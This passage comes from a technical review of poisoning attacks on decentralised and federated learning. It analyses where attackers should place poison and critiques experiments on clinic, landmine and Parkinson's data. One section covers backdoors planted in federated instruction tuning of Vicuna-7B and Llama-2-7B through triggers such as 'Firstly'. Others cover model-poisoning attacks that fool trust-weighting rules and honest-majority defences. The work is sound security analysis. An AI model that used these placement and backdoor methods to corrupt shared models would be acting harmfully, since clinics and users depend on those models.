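Every column adds up to 3. The columns of $W$ sum to one, and so do the columns of every power of $W$, so each node emits a total exposure of $T$ over $T$ rounds. A well-connected clinic therefore puts the same amount of poison into the network as an isolated one, and the two differ only in where it ends up.

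This gives a simpler way to read BPI. A set of $m$ attackers in a network of $n$ nodes emits $mT$ in total, but some of that lands on the attackers themselves, where the score doesn't count it. The definition can therefore be rewritten as

$$\Phi_T=\frac{1}{n-m}\Big(mT-\sum_{i,k\in\mathcal B}S_{ik}\Big)$$

With $m$ fixed, only the subtracted sum depends on the placement. The best set is the one that wastes the least exposure on itself and on fellow attackers. For a single attacker on the line, that is clinic 3, which wastes 0.93, narrowly ahead of clinics 2 and 4 at 0.96. The end clinics waste 1.70. With two attackers, the distance between them matters more:

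| Attackers | Wasted on the attackers | Reaching honest clinics | BPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 2.37 | 3.63 | 1.21 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.74 | 3.26 | 1.09 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.15 | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 5 | 3.41 | 2.59 | 0.86 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.44 | 2.56 | 0.85 |
| 1 and 2 | 4.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |

The best single node, clinic 3, isn't in the best pair. This affects how an attacker should search a network too large to check every combination. Gabrielli and Tolomei first use a greedy method, which adds one node at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most. On the line, it picks clinic 3 and then an end clinic, say clinic 1, a pair that ranks third in the table. Their second method starts from the greedy answer and swaps single nodes for as long as a swap helps. Here it moves to clinics 1 and 4 and then to the best pair, clinics 2 and 4, though swapping isn't guaranteed to find the best set in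 every network.

### When the attacker has one target in mind

BPI excludes the attackers' own models, so under direct placement, where the poisoned clinic is the victim, it omits the victim's model. To compare placements against a chosen target, we can adapt BPI by using only the target's row of $S$ and keeping the entry for the target itself.

When clinic 1 is the target, its exposure over three rounds is 1.70 to poison at clinic 1, 1.00 at clinic 2, 0.26 at clinic 3 and 0.04 at clinic 4. Poison at clinic 5 takes four rounds to arrive, so it contributes nothing. Clinics 2 to 5 together contribute 1.30, so poisoning all four still affects clinic 1 less than poisoning clinic 1 alone. Their combined contribution overtakes clinic 1's in the sixth round.

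Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014) interpreted a similar sum this way in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, a study of how news travels through villages. They add up powers of a matrix of contact probabilities to get a "hearing matrix", whose entries give the expected number of times one person hears news that started with another. Adding up a person's entries over all listeners measures how well that person spreads news, and the entries for a single listener show whose news reaches them.

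The adapted measure can reverse the ranking of attacker sets. Suppose the targets are clinics 1 and 2 and the attacker can poison two clinics. Poisoning both targets gives them a combined exposure of 4.67. The six hybrid choices, each with one target and one non-target, give between 2.00 and 3.74, and the best indirect choice, clinics 3 and 4, gives 1.30. Yet clinics 1 and 2 are the worst pair in the BPI table, because BPI treats the damage a direct attacker wants as waste.

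Direct placement doesn't always give the highest exposure. With clinic 2 as the target, poison at clinic 1 gives an exposure of 1.00 and poison at clinic 2 gives 0.96. This is because clinic 2 passes its poison on to two neighbours, while clinic 1 keeps more of its own and passes the rest only to clinic 2. The order also depends on when we measure, and these figures describe the models just after averaging. If clinic 2 then trains once more on its poisoned records before using its model, its exposure rises by another 1.00, and direct placement leads by 1.96 to 1.00.

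### Why distance fades over a long run

Chen and colleagues give the conditions under which repeated averaging brings every node to the same model. Each row and column of $W$ must sum to one, and every eigenvalue except the first must be smaller than one in absolute value. Every entry of $W^t$ then approaches $1/n$. Once the entries are close to this value, each further round adds about $1/n$ to a target's exposure to every node, wherever that node is in the network.

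The largest of those other eigenvalues determines how fast the unevenness in $W^t$ shrinks. For the five clinics it is 0.873, so the unevenness eventually halves about every five rounds. In a line of 50 clinics, halving takes more than 500 rounds, so distance would matter throughout most realistic training runs.

The table shows how clinic 1's total exposure divides among the five possible sources if the poison at each is equally strong. The last row adds information that BPI omits.

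| Training | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Clinic 3 | Clinic 4 | Clinic 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 57% | 33% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 30 rounds | 29% | 25% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| 300 rounds | 21% | 20% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Long run, if training removes a fifth of the drift each round | 46% | 31% | 13% | 6% | 4% |

In the first three rows, the advantage of being close disappears only in relative terms. Clinic 1's exposure to itself remains about five pushes greater than its exposure to clinic 5, but both totals keep growing, so the difference becomes a small fraction of them.

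That growth comes from leaving out clean data, which pulls the models back, as it did in the two-clinic example. *DICE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives an approximation for how one batch of data at one node affects the loss at nodes several links away. Like BPI, it multiplies the mixing weights along each route and adds up the routes. But each intermediate training step also multiplies the effect by $I-\eta H$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves at that node. A suitably small training step therefore shrinks the effect where the loss curves upwards, but not where the loss is flat.

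For the last row of the table, I replaced this factor with 0.8 at every clinic. Old pushes then fade before they spread evenly, and clinic 1 stays 13 times as exposed to its own poison as to clinic 5's, however long training lasts. The right factor for a real model is unknown and would differ between directions, so the claim that distance stops mattering is safest for pushes that honest training doesn't correct.

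### When some nodes emit more than others

Equal emission depends on the averaging rule. The older intuition that central nodes are the influential ones comes from statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model of opinion, in which people repeatedly average their views with those of others. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains that a person's weight in the final consensus is their entry in the left eigenvector of the weight matrix, the row of numbers that stays the same when multiplied by the matrix. People gain influence when others listen to them, especially influential others. With Metropolis weights, all the entries of this eigenvector are equal.

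The simplest alternative gives every model in a node's neighbourhood the same weight, including the node's own. *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues, 2026) shows that a node's long-run influence is then proportional to its number of neighbours plus one. *Distributed Detection over Adaptive Networks* (2016) gives the same formula for networks of sensors. If one clinic is linked to four others that have no other links, it gets 5/13 of the influence and each of the others gets 2/13. Metropolis weights would give each clinic 1/5.

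On the five-clinic line with this rule, clinic 2 emits 3.46 over three rounds and clinic 1 emits 2.42. Just after averaging, clinic 1 is more exposed to poison at clinic 2 (1.32) than to its own (1.26). To assess a network, a defender therefore needs the actual weights as well as a map of the links.

Sakarvadia, Hudson and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect with harmless data in *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning*. They gave one node in a 33-node network a small set of unusual examples and trained for 40 rounds. When they moved the examples from the best-connected node to the second, third and fourth best, fewer nodes learned them. Giving well-connected neighbours more weight in the averaging raised accuracy on the unusual data by an average of 123%. Poison is also unusual data that few nodes hold, so this weighting would probably help an attacker who has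 reached a hub.

Some designers deliberately give nodes unequal influence, for example because one clinic has far more data. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of doing this in *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning*. The designer can multiply the important node's loss by a larger factor and keep the columns of $W$ summing to one, or leave the losses unchanged and build the unequal influence into $W$. Both methods aim at the same weighted objective, but only the second changes the emission totals. With the first, every push travels equally well, but poisoned data at the important node produces a bigger push.

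### The case against choosing the most central nodes

*Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that choosing the nodes with the highest eigenvector centrality is not the best strategy for an attacker without BPI. Eigenvector centrality scores each node in proportion to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so a node ranks highly if it is linked to others that rank highly.

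They compare the models under attack with the models from a hypothetical run in which every node is honest, and add up the differences with each node weighted by its centrality $v_j$. Under their assumptions, averaging leaves this weighted sum unchanged, so only the gradients, the directions in which training moves the models, can alter it. The attackers $A$ contribute directly. The honest nodes $H$ contribute because their gradients change once their models have drifted. Writing $a_j$ and $h_j$ for these contributions, summed over the rounds, the paper states a lower bound on the expected squared difference between the two sets of models:

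$$\eta^2\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_{j\in A}v_j a_j\Big\|^2-\eta^2\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_{j\in H}v_j h_j\Big\|^2$$

Choosing central attackers tends to raise the first term of the bound. The second term depends on the honest nodes' data and on how many attackers are near them, and it may also rise. Piaseczny and colleagues conclude that the most central set of attackers will not generally maximise the bound.

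The proof's assumptions undermine this argument. It requires links that work in both directions and the same number of neighbours at every node. In a connected network of that kind, every node has the same eigenvector centrality, so the strategy under criticism, choosing the most central nodes, gives no reason to prefer one node over another. The proof also requires the attackers' gradients to stay above a minimum throughout training. An attacker who recalculates the poison every round, as in the paper's experiments, might manage that, but a fixed set of bad records may have less effect as the node's model learns to fit them.

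The argument has two further problems. First, a set that fails to maximise a lower bound on the damage could still maximise the damage. Second, the lower bound, which subtracts one squared term from the other, doesn't always hold. If the attackers contribute 2 and the honest nodes contribute $-1$, the squared total is 1, but the difference of the squares is 3. We should expect opposite signs like these when clean data counteracts the poison. Halving the first squared term makes the bound valid without changing the reasoning about centrality.

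The conclusion is still right, as the line of five clinics shows. Clinic 3 has the highest eigenvector centrality, followed by clinics 2 and 4, which tie, so an attacker using the strategy picks clinic 3 and one of its neighbours. This pair delivers 2.56 to the honest clinics over three rounds, compared with 3.63 from clinics 2 and 4. Even the two least central clinics, at the ends of the line, deliver slightly more, at 2.59. After 30 rounds the central pair has delivered 34.2, still less than the best pair's 36.0.

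The central pair loses even when emission is unequal. If each clinic gives every model in its neighbourhood the same weight, the central clinics emit more, and the two end clinics fall to 2.31. But clinics 2 and 4 still beat the central pair, by 4.34 to 3.12, because neighbouring attackers waste so much of their poison on each other.

The spacing between attackers also matters in networks that meet the assumptions of the proof. In the ring of six clinics, where every clinic has the same centrality, two attackers deliver 2.59 to the honest clinics over three rounds if they are side by side and 4.00 if they are on opposite sides. Experiments are needed to measure how much these differences affect accuracy and backdoors.

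### A server that averages everyone

When a server weights all clients equally, every entry of $W$ is $1/n$. Multiplying this matrix by itself changes nothing, so $W^t=W$ in every round and

$$S_{ik}=\frac{T}{n},\qquad \Phi_T=\frac{mT}{n}$$

for every pair of nodes and every set of $m$ attackers. With six clinics and 30 rounds, clinic A has an exposure of 5 to its own poison and 5 to poison at any other clinic. As Gabrielli and Tolomei point out, placement then makes no difference to how far or how fast the poison travels.

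The choice of which clinic to poison can still affect the damage. If the server weights clinics by how much data they hold, as in McMahan and colleagues' method, poisoning a large clinic matters more than poisoning a small one. The same number of bad records may also change the model update more at one clinic than at another. But whichever clinic is poisoned, all the clinics are equally exposed, including the poisoned one.

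The equal averaging, not the wiring alone, produces this result. Suppose clinic A replaces the server at the centre, linked to the other five, but all six use Metropolis weights, which give every link a weight of $1/6$. Poison at B now takes two rounds to reach C, and only $1/36$ of the first push has arrived by then. A server would have delivered $1/6$ of it after one round.

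## Experiments that compare direct, indirect and hybrid placement

In the worked examples of coupled training, direct poison moved the targets' models further than indirect poison of the same strength, and a mixture of the two usually had an intermediate effect. Zhao et al. and Sun et al. tested this ordering on real data, with poison optimised for each placement. Both found direct placement far more effective. Their results for indirect and hybrid placement are harder to interpret, partly because some effects were very small and partly because of how the researchers chose the source nodes.

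### The first comparison

Zhao and colleagues used three datasets. Sarcos has seven tasks, each of which is to predict the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 measurements. Landmine has 29 tasks from different minefields, each of which is to tell mines from clutter in radar images. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, which they split into ten yes-or-no tasks, one per digit. Each task had 300 images of its digit and 300 of the others.

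They drew about half the tasks at random as targets and used the rest as the sources of the indirect attack, repeating the draw four times for each dataset. Sarcos and Landmine have an odd number of tasks, so the direct attacker had one more source than the indirect attacker (four against three on Sarcos, and 15 against 14 on Landmine). On Sarcos this is a third more poisoned tasks, which gives direct placement an advantage. As a baseline, they also ran both placements with randomly chosen poison.

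Direct placement did more damage than indirect placement at the same percentage of poison. On Sarcos, direct poison equal to 30% of the clean data raised the targets' average squared error by about 50%. The strength of the indirect attack depended on the random draw, and optimised indirect poison did more damage than random direct poison in one Sarcos draw but less in another. We should expect this variation if the coupling factor differs between pairs of tasks. The variation also means an attacker who can pick the most useful sources would probably do better than these random draws suggest.

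On MNIST, indirect placement had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues explain that a few hundred images are enough to learn a good classifier for one digit, so each task needs little help from the others and the learned correlations between tasks stay low. Indirect attacks depend on these correlations, so they have little influence on the target task. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by cutting the number of images per task and checking whether the indirect attack grew stronger.

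More poison didn't always help the attacker on MNIST either. Once the amount of poison passed 10% of the clean data, the targets' performance on test images improved slightly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the attack, which works on the training loss, had already done all the damage it could to test performance.

This comparison did not include hybrid attacks, which Zhao and colleagues used only in their other experiments.

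### Five federated datasets

Sun and colleagues added the hybrid attack and moved the comparison to federated nodes. They used the endoscopy images from six clinics, which they call EndAD, along with phone sensor data from 30 people, radar data from 29 minefields, and medical measurements from 42 patients with Parkinson's disease. The phone task was to tell sitting from other activities. The Parkinson's task was to predict each patient's total and motor symptom scores, which count as two datasets.

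For each dataset, the experiments targeted a random half of the nodes. Every placement used the same number of sources, with 20% poison at each source. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the paper's standard errors. The first three rows show the percentage of wrong answers. The Parkinson's rows show the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical size of a mistake in symptom score points.

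| Dataset (nodes) | No attack | Random direct | Direct | Indirect | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndAD (6) | 6.9 ± 0.5 | 7.7 ± 1.1 | 28.6 ± 3.7 | 7.3 ± 0.6 | 16.2 ± 2.3 |
| Human Activity (30) | 2.6 ± 0.8 | 3.3 ± 0.7 | 29.4 ± 3.0 | 3.4 ± 0.3 | 17.8 ± 2.8 |
| Landmine (29) | 5.7 ± 0.3 | 6.0 ± 0.4 | 13.6 ± 0.5 | 7.4 ± 0.4 | 9.6 ± 0.3 |
| Parkinson-Total (42) | 6.3 ± 0.5 | 13.7 ± 2.1 | 44.9 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 0.8 | 22.0 ± 3.2 |
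| Parkinson-Motor (42) | 4.1 ± 0.5 | 11.5 ± 2.5 | 33.0 ± 3.8 | 6.9 ± 1.2 | 17.0 ± 3.8 |

Direct placement did the most damage on every dataset, by margins much larger than the errors. On the phone data, it left the targets with nearly useless models that were wrong 29% of the time. A model that never answered "sitting" would be wrong about 17% of the time if the six activities in the data were about equally common.

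The "random direct" column shows how much of this came from the design of the poison. On the three classification datasets, placing random samples directly in the targets raised the error by less than one percentage point, which is within the noise. On the Parkinson's data, random samples more than doubled the error. The loss function is a likely reason. Sun and colleagues trained the Parkinson's models with squared error, under which a sample has more influence the worse the model fits it. For classification they used the hinge loss, which caps each sample's influence.

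### How much indirect placement achieved

To compare the placements across datasets, we can subtract the error without an attack from the error under each attack, then divide the indirect rise by the direct rise. The last column shows the indirect rise divided by its standard error, treating the attacked and clean averages as independent. Values below about two in that column could easily be noise.

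| Dataset | Rise from direct | Rise from indirect | Indirect as share of direct | Indirect rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndAD | 21.7 | 0.4 | 2% | 0.5 |
| Human Activity | 26.8 | 0.9 | 3% | 0.9 |
| Landmine | 8.0 | 1.7 | 22% | 3.6 |
| Parkinson-Total | 38.6 | 1.5 | 4% | 1.6 |
| Parkinson-Motor | 28.9 | 2.7 | 9% | 2.1 |

Only the Landmine result is clear. The motor score is borderline, and the other three results are within the noise. This assumes that the printed errors are labelled correctly in the paper. If they are standard deviations across the ten runs, the values in the last column would be about three times larger, and only the EndAD result would remain in doubt.

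Sun and colleagues overstate their results when they write that all the attack strategies affected all the datasets. Random indirect poison on EndAD, for example, raised the average error only from 6.881% to 6.888%.

Random direct poison did more damage than optimised indirect poison on three of the five datasets (EndAD and both Parkinson's scores). The EndAD gap is small compared with the errors. The gap is 2.6 standard errors for the total Parkinson's score and 1.7 for the motor score. So there is some evidence that an unskilled attacker inside the target nodes can do more damage than a skilled one outside them, but it comes from one group of patients. On Landmine, optimised indirect poison clearly did more damage than random direct poison.

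Sun and colleagues attribute Landmine's different result to the learned relationship matrix, in which the targets and sources were highly correlated on Landmine and only weakly correlated on the Parkinson's data. This agrees with the theory, but the pattern depends on how we measure damage. Landmine's 22% is high partly because the direct attack did so little there. Relative to the error before the attack, the indirect attack raised error by 31% on Landmine, 33% on Human Activity and 66% on the motor score. By this measure, the motor score looks most vulnerable to indirect placement, despite its weak correlations. Classification and regression errors have different units, so neither measure is obviously right, and five datasets are too few to establish what makes indirect attacks work.

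A better test would vary only the coupling between the models. Sun and colleagues set $\lambda_1$, the weight on the term that ties the models together, to 0.001 in every experiment. That is probably weak coupling, though the scale depends on the data. The table therefore doesn't show how quickly indirect damage grows as the coupling gets stronger. The approximations in AT²FL may also have weakened the indirect attack.

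The experiments varied the amount of poison from 5% to 40% of each source's clean data. Direct placement was more effective than indirect placement at every amount. On EndAD, the indirect attack had almost no effect at any amount, so using more poison within this range would not have helped. The paper gives the same explanation as for MNIST, that each clinic could learn a good classifier without the others.

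### The hybrid attack was a diluted direct attack

Sun and colleagues drew the hybrid sources at random from *all* the nodes, so only half of them were targets on average. The average hybrid attacker therefore had weak sources in place of half of the direct attacker's valuable ones. For this reason, the hybrid column doesn't establish that mixing targets and non-targets is a poor strategy, even though it seems to.

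The six-clinic example predicts a hybrid error about midway between the other two, and the results roughly agree:

| Dataset | Midpoint of direct and indirect | Measured hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| EndAD | 18.0 | 16.2 |
| Human Activity | 16.4 | 17.8 |
| Landmine | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Parkinson-Total | 26.4 | 22.0 |
| Parkinson-Motor | 19.9 | 17.0 |

Only the Landmine gap is larger than two standard errors, and there the hybrid attack did worse than the midpoint. The averages are therefore no evidence that poison in targets and poison in non-targets reinforce each other. Such an effect could still exist without showing in the averages, because each one combines draws with many targets and draws with few, and the paper does not report the damage separately for each number of targets among the sources.

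The experiment also doesn't test the hybrid attack that a defender is most likely to worry about, in which someone who has already poisoned every target poisons other nodes too. As a rough guess, if the direct and indirect increases in error add up, poisoning all 29 minefields would raise the Landmine error to about 15.4%, compared with 13.6% for the direct attack. On EndAD, poisoning the extra clinics would raise the error from 28.6% to 29.0%. The actual increase could be smaller if the damage is already close to its limit, or larger if the extra poison strengthens the links between nodes.

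A fair test must also hold the total amount of poison constant. If the clinics were equally large, 20% poison at all six would use as many poisoned samples as 40% at the three targets. Sun and colleagues ran the direct attack at 40% but didn't report an attack on all six clinics, so we can't tell which placement is more effective for the same number of poisoned samples.

The random draw also leaves open whether an attacker who can reach targets A and B but not C should stop at those two, put more poison into them, or add D. Comparing these options requires every attack to include A and B.

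### One poisoned client among neural networks

Both comparisons used linear models, which predict a weighted sum of the inputs or, for classification, apply a threshold to that sum. In the University of Zurich master's thesis *Attack Strategies and Robustness Certification in Decentralized FMTL Systems*, Wang (2025) attacked neural networks that learn related tasks without a central server. The thesis measures the damage both at the attacked client and at clients with clean data, but it does not compare the three placements directly.

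Six clients formed two groups of three. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one group learned to recognise animals and the other vehicles. On CelebA, a collection of portraits, one group learned to recognise attributes such as smiling and the other to locate points on the face. Each client's network had a backbone, which turns an image into features, and a head, which turns the features into answers. The clients shared only their backbones. In each of 15 rounds, the members of each group averaged their backbones, and a further step then combined the two groups' updates in a way meant to limit conflicts between the tasks.

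Wang always attacked the first client of the first group. Damage at that client corresponds to direct placement, while damage at its two peers corresponds to indirect placement from a single source. The table shows how much the F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, changed relative to a run with no attack. The figures for peers are averages across both peers.

| Attack on one client | CIFAR-10: attacked client | CIFAR-10: peers | CelebA: attacked client | CelebA: peers |
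|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | −93.2% | +0.3% | −76.5% | about 0% |
| Patch over 64% of each image | −18.3% | +2.0% | −30.8% | within 3% |
| Reversed updates | −13.5% | −9.0% | −10.5% | −7.7% |
| Updates multiplied by five | −77.0% | −6.5% | −45.4% | −12.2% |

The first two rows show data poisoning, which harmed the attacked client almost exclusively. Random wrong labels lowered that client's F1 score on animals from 0.77 to 0.05, while its peers' scores barely changed. A milder attack that relabelled every cat as a dog lowered the client's score to 0.63 and again had almost no effect on its peers' scores.

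The private heads probably explain much of this. The attacked client trained its head on wrong labels, and no other client received that head. Every client also trained once more on its own data before the final test, so the attacked client trained on the wrong labels again. Its performance could therefore collapse even if the shared backbone were undamaged. In a system that averages whole models, the same labels might harm the other clients more and the attacked client less.

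The last two rows are model poisoning, which harmed the peers too. Reversed updates are so effective because they cancel out other clients' updates. If all three clients would normally move the backbone by the same amount and one reverses its update, the average is $(1+1-1)/3$, so the backbone moves only a third as far. If one client instead multiplies its update by five, the average is $(1+1+5)/3$, so the backbone overshoots, moving more than twice as far as it should.

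An attacker who can send false models can also exploit the way nodes decide for themselves whom to trust. *Byzantine Resilient Distributed Multi-Task Learning* (Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a common rule that weights each neighbour by the inverse square of the distance between its model and an estimate of the node's own best model. Suppose a clinic's current model and an honest neighbour's model are both at distance 1 from this estimate, and a false model is at distance 0.1. The false model then gets a weight of $100/102$, or 98%. By keeping its false models this close to the estimate, the attacker can steer the clinic step by step towards a bad model. An attacker who only alters records would find it much harder to position a model so precisely.

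Wang's results need some caution because each attack ran only once per dataset, and even clients that should have been unaffected varied between runs. In the run with random labels, the three vehicle clients' losses changed by between −22% and +15%, although their F1 scores moved by less than 2%. Small changes at the peers are therefore weak evidence. The evidence of harm from false updates is stronger, because the peers got worse under both attacks and on both datasets.

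The thesis also includes an attack named AT2FL after the algorithm of Sun and colleagues, but the procedure is very different. Wang's version slightly shifts the attacked client's own images in the direction that raises that client's loss, then trains on them with their correct labels. Unlike the original, it has no separate target nodes or relationship matrix. Training on such images is also a standard way to make a network more robust.

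Stronger settings made the training fail with invalid numbers, so Wang limited the attack to tiny shifts in the first eight batches. On CIFAR-10, the attacked client's F1 score fell by 11.7%, but the peers' scores rose by 4.9% on average. Wang attributes the improvement to the measures that kept training stable. We can't infer from this result how the original AT²FL would perform against neural networks.

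### What nobody has tested yet

No later study appears to have compared all three placements again. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues observe that most published attacks are direct, because researchers usually assume the attacker has access to the targets. Wang reviewed five years of work and found almost no systematic studies of poisoning in decentralised multi-task learning.

Related experiments show that the containment in the Zurich thesis isn't universal. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports that wrong labels spread over several links in a vehicle network and gradually corrupted its learning. That attack poisoned between 25 and 70 of the roughly 94 nodes that held data, compared with one of six in the thesis. The number of sources may matter a great deal, since Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized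 Federated Averaging to Bad Data* that the same bad data did far more harm when spread over many nodes than when concentrated at one.

The two optimised comparisons have the opposite limitation, because about half of all nodes were sources in every attack. That share is conceivable in a network of six clinics but not in one of a million phones. The largest network tested had 42 nodes. Every attack also had about as many targets as sources, so the comparisons don't cover an attacker who uses many nodes against a single victim, the case where indirect placement might do best.

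Their indirect attacker also uses the targets' own clean data to design the poison, while a real attacker would usually have to guess that data. But a real attacker could choose sources with strong links to the targets, whereas both papers chose sources at random. These two differences affect the result in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the experiments which has the larger effect.

Finally, the attacker could choose the poison more freely than most real attackers could. For EndAD, Sun and colleagues used a neural network to turn each endoscopy image into 128 numbers, then let the attacker inject any 128 numbers within a limit on their overall size. An attacker at a clinic would have to supply actual images, and there may be no image that produces the numbers the algorithm selects. This restriction would weaken all three placements, so it casts more doubt on the direct attack's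 28.6% error than on how the three rank.

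## Experiments where all nodes share or personalise one model

In the comparisons by Zhao et al. and Sun et al., every node had its own model. When a server instead sends everyone the same averaged model, all clients are equally exposed wherever the poison is, so the damage depends on how many clients hold poison, how often they take part in training and how their data compare with everyone else's. If clients then adapt the shared model to their own data, whether the target's own data are poisoned matters again.

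### Few clients or many

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, planted backdoors in language models. Over 100 rounds, ten clients fine-tuned Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B to answer factual questions. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string such as "cf". In the scenario, all the clients are honest but unknowingly use contaminated data that an attacker has published.

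The table adds each test's share of poison in the whole training set, assuming that the clients held equal amounts of data.

| Clients with poison | Poison in each | Poison in all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | over 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | over 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 6% | 6% | about 95% |

Ten lightly poisoned clients passed 70%, while four heavily poisoned clients passed 60% with twice as much poison in total. This suggests that spreading poison across clients helps the attacker, as Sabella and colleagues found in peer-to-peer networks. A likely reason is that poisoned examples stop changing a client's model once the model has learned them. Zhao, Hu and Liu observed this as a backdoor signal that rose early in training and then faded. Extra poison at the same client may therefore add little, while poison at another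 client adds a second update in the same direction.

A stricter test would compare 20% poison in one client with 2% in each of ten. Zhao, Hu and Liu also found that when more clients hold poisoned data, each needs less of it to reach 60% attack success, but that would be true even if only the total amount of poison mattered.

Adding more attackers strengthens some backdoors more than others. In *SoK*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier with 50 clients and raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24. Attack success rose by between about 4% and 37%, depending on the attack, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

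Lowering overall accuracy seems to take many more clients than planting a backdoor. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reports that wrong labels at up to 5% of clients had a negligible effect on spam and malware detectors. Even poisoning a quarter of the samples at 40% of clients did little harm. Clean clients probably correct this damage because they hold similar examples with the right labels. They seldom hold examples with a rare trigger, so their training does little to remove a backdoor.

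An older method, the distributed backdoor attack of 2019, splits the trigger among malicious clients. Each client trains on one piece of the pattern, and the attacker later shows the model the whole pattern. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, giving every malicious client the same complete trigger worked better on average. Its success rate was 73% on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40% and 63% for the split trigger. These averages include runs with defences. The split attack also amplifies its updates, so it isn't purely data poisoning.

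### When the clients' data differ

Honest clients with very different data pull the shared model in different directions. If 100 honest updates of length 1 all point the same way, their sum has length 100. If they are all at right angles, the sum has length $\sqrt{100}=10$, and ten attackers who send updates of length 1 in a single direction can match it.

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called COLLAPOIS, which is based on this idea. The attacker first trains a backdoored model $X$ on data pooled from the compromised clients. Whenever the server selects one of these clients, the client sends the update $\psi(X-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the current shared model and $\psi$ is a random number between $a$ and $b$ (0.9 and 1 in the main experiments). This is model poisoning, because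 the compromised clients calculate their updates from $X$ instead of training on bad data each round.

For the worst case, in which every honest update pulls against the attackers, Lai and colleagues derive a minimum share of compromised clients:

$$\frac{|\mathcal C|}{|N|}\ \ge\ \frac{2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}{a+b+2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}$$

Here $|\mathcal C|$ is the number of compromised clients and $|N|$ is the total number of clients. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation, in radians, of the angle between an honest update and the line of the attackers' combined update. More diverse data widens these angles, so the attacker needs to compromise fewer clients.

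The result is qualitatively sound, but its numbers are unreliable at wide angles because the derivation replaces $\cos\beta$ with $1-\beta^2/2$, which is too small there. If every angle is 81 degrees, the formula gives a minimum of 0% of clients, while the exact cosine gives about 14%.

Diversity had only a small measured effect. With 1% of clients compromised, average attack success was 83.3% when each client's data came mostly from a few classes and 79.9% when the clients' data were nearly alike. The number of attackers was fixed, so this result only indirectly supports the claim about needing fewer attackers.

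The advantage also depends on coordination that ordinary data poisoning lacks. When poisoned clients train on their own varied data, their updates are about as scattered as those of honest clients. Lai and colleagues tried ordinary data poisoning on tweets divided among 5,600 clients, and its success varied only modestly with how diverse the data was.

Results from other experiments conflict on whether diversity helps the attacker. In *BDPFL*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the split-trigger attack became much less successful as the data became more diverse. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the effect depended on the attack, which helps to explain the conflict. With a complete trigger, diversity raised success in all four comparisons (two datasets and two training methods), in one case from 50% to 90%. With a split trigger, it lowered success in three of the four, in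 one case from 45% to 18%. Some of the increase may be because defences work less well on diverse data.

### How often poisoned clients take part

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that a malicious client can attack only in rounds for which the server selects it. In the tweet experiments by Lai and colleagues, each of the 5,600 clients had a 1% chance of selection in each round. About 95% of rounds would include no compromised clients if there were five of them, and about 57% would include none if there were 56.

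A backdoor therefore has to survive many rounds of honest training. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the success of COLLAPOIS fell by about 1% after 40 rounds. The success of model replacement, an older attack designed to overwrite the shared model in one step, fell by 40%. The comparison doesn't separate how long each backdoor lasts from how often the compromised clients return to renew it.

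Many experiments make participation easier for the attacker. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues selected ten of 100 clients per round, always including the same three attackers. Attackers made up 30% of each round, compared with an average of 3% under random selection. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selected 30 of 120 clients per round and fixed the malicious share at 20%, so it did not vary between rounds.

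The number of malicious clients can vary widely between rounds. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with 40 malicious clients among 100, from which the server draws 20 at a time. A draw contains eight malicious clients on average, but in about one round in ten most of the clients drawn are malicious. In those rounds, defences that assume an honest majority can remove honest clients instead of malicious ones.

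Selecting clients at random doesn't protect a system if enough of them are malicious. *XFED* (2026) describes a simulation in which the server selected 1% of 10,000 clients each round. Under one defence, the attack's impact rose from 22 to 73 as the malicious share of clients grew from 5% to 20%. Those attackers sent crafted updates, so poisoned data alone might have less effect.

The amount of local training between rounds may matter too. In Syros and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the clients were malicious, and each held poisoned data equal to 1.25% of its clean data, or about 0.25% across the whole system. Attack success still reached 96.5% in one setting. The researchers argue that longer local training fits each client's model more closely to that client's own data and so weakens the backdoor.

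Their results support this only loosely. Seven of the ten settings they list as most vulnerable used two passes over the local data per round, and none used 20. But increasing the passes from two to five, with other settings unchanged, lowered success from 89.7% to 86.6% in one case and raised it from 91.3% to 94.8% in another.

### Which clients the attack reaches

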